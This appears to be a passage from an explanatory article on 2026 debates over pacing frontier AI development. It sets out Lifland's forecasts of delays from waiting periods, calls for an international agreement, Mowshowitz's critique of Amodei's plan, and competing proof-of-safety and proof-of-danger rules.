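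Still others think the plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time it would gain. In the group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has also postponed a major training run by six weeks. In the model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These figures are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low.

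Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because that is far longer than America's lead over China, he thinks it would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. If learning to control such systems will take many years, a few more months of evidence may only confirm that nobody has yet learned how.

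The proposals also differ on who would have to prove what. Under Amodei's plan, the government could block a model if it posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is immature. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring laboratories to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. When the evidence is unclear, a model would probably go ahead under a rule that requires proof of danger, but would have to wait under one that requires proof of safety.
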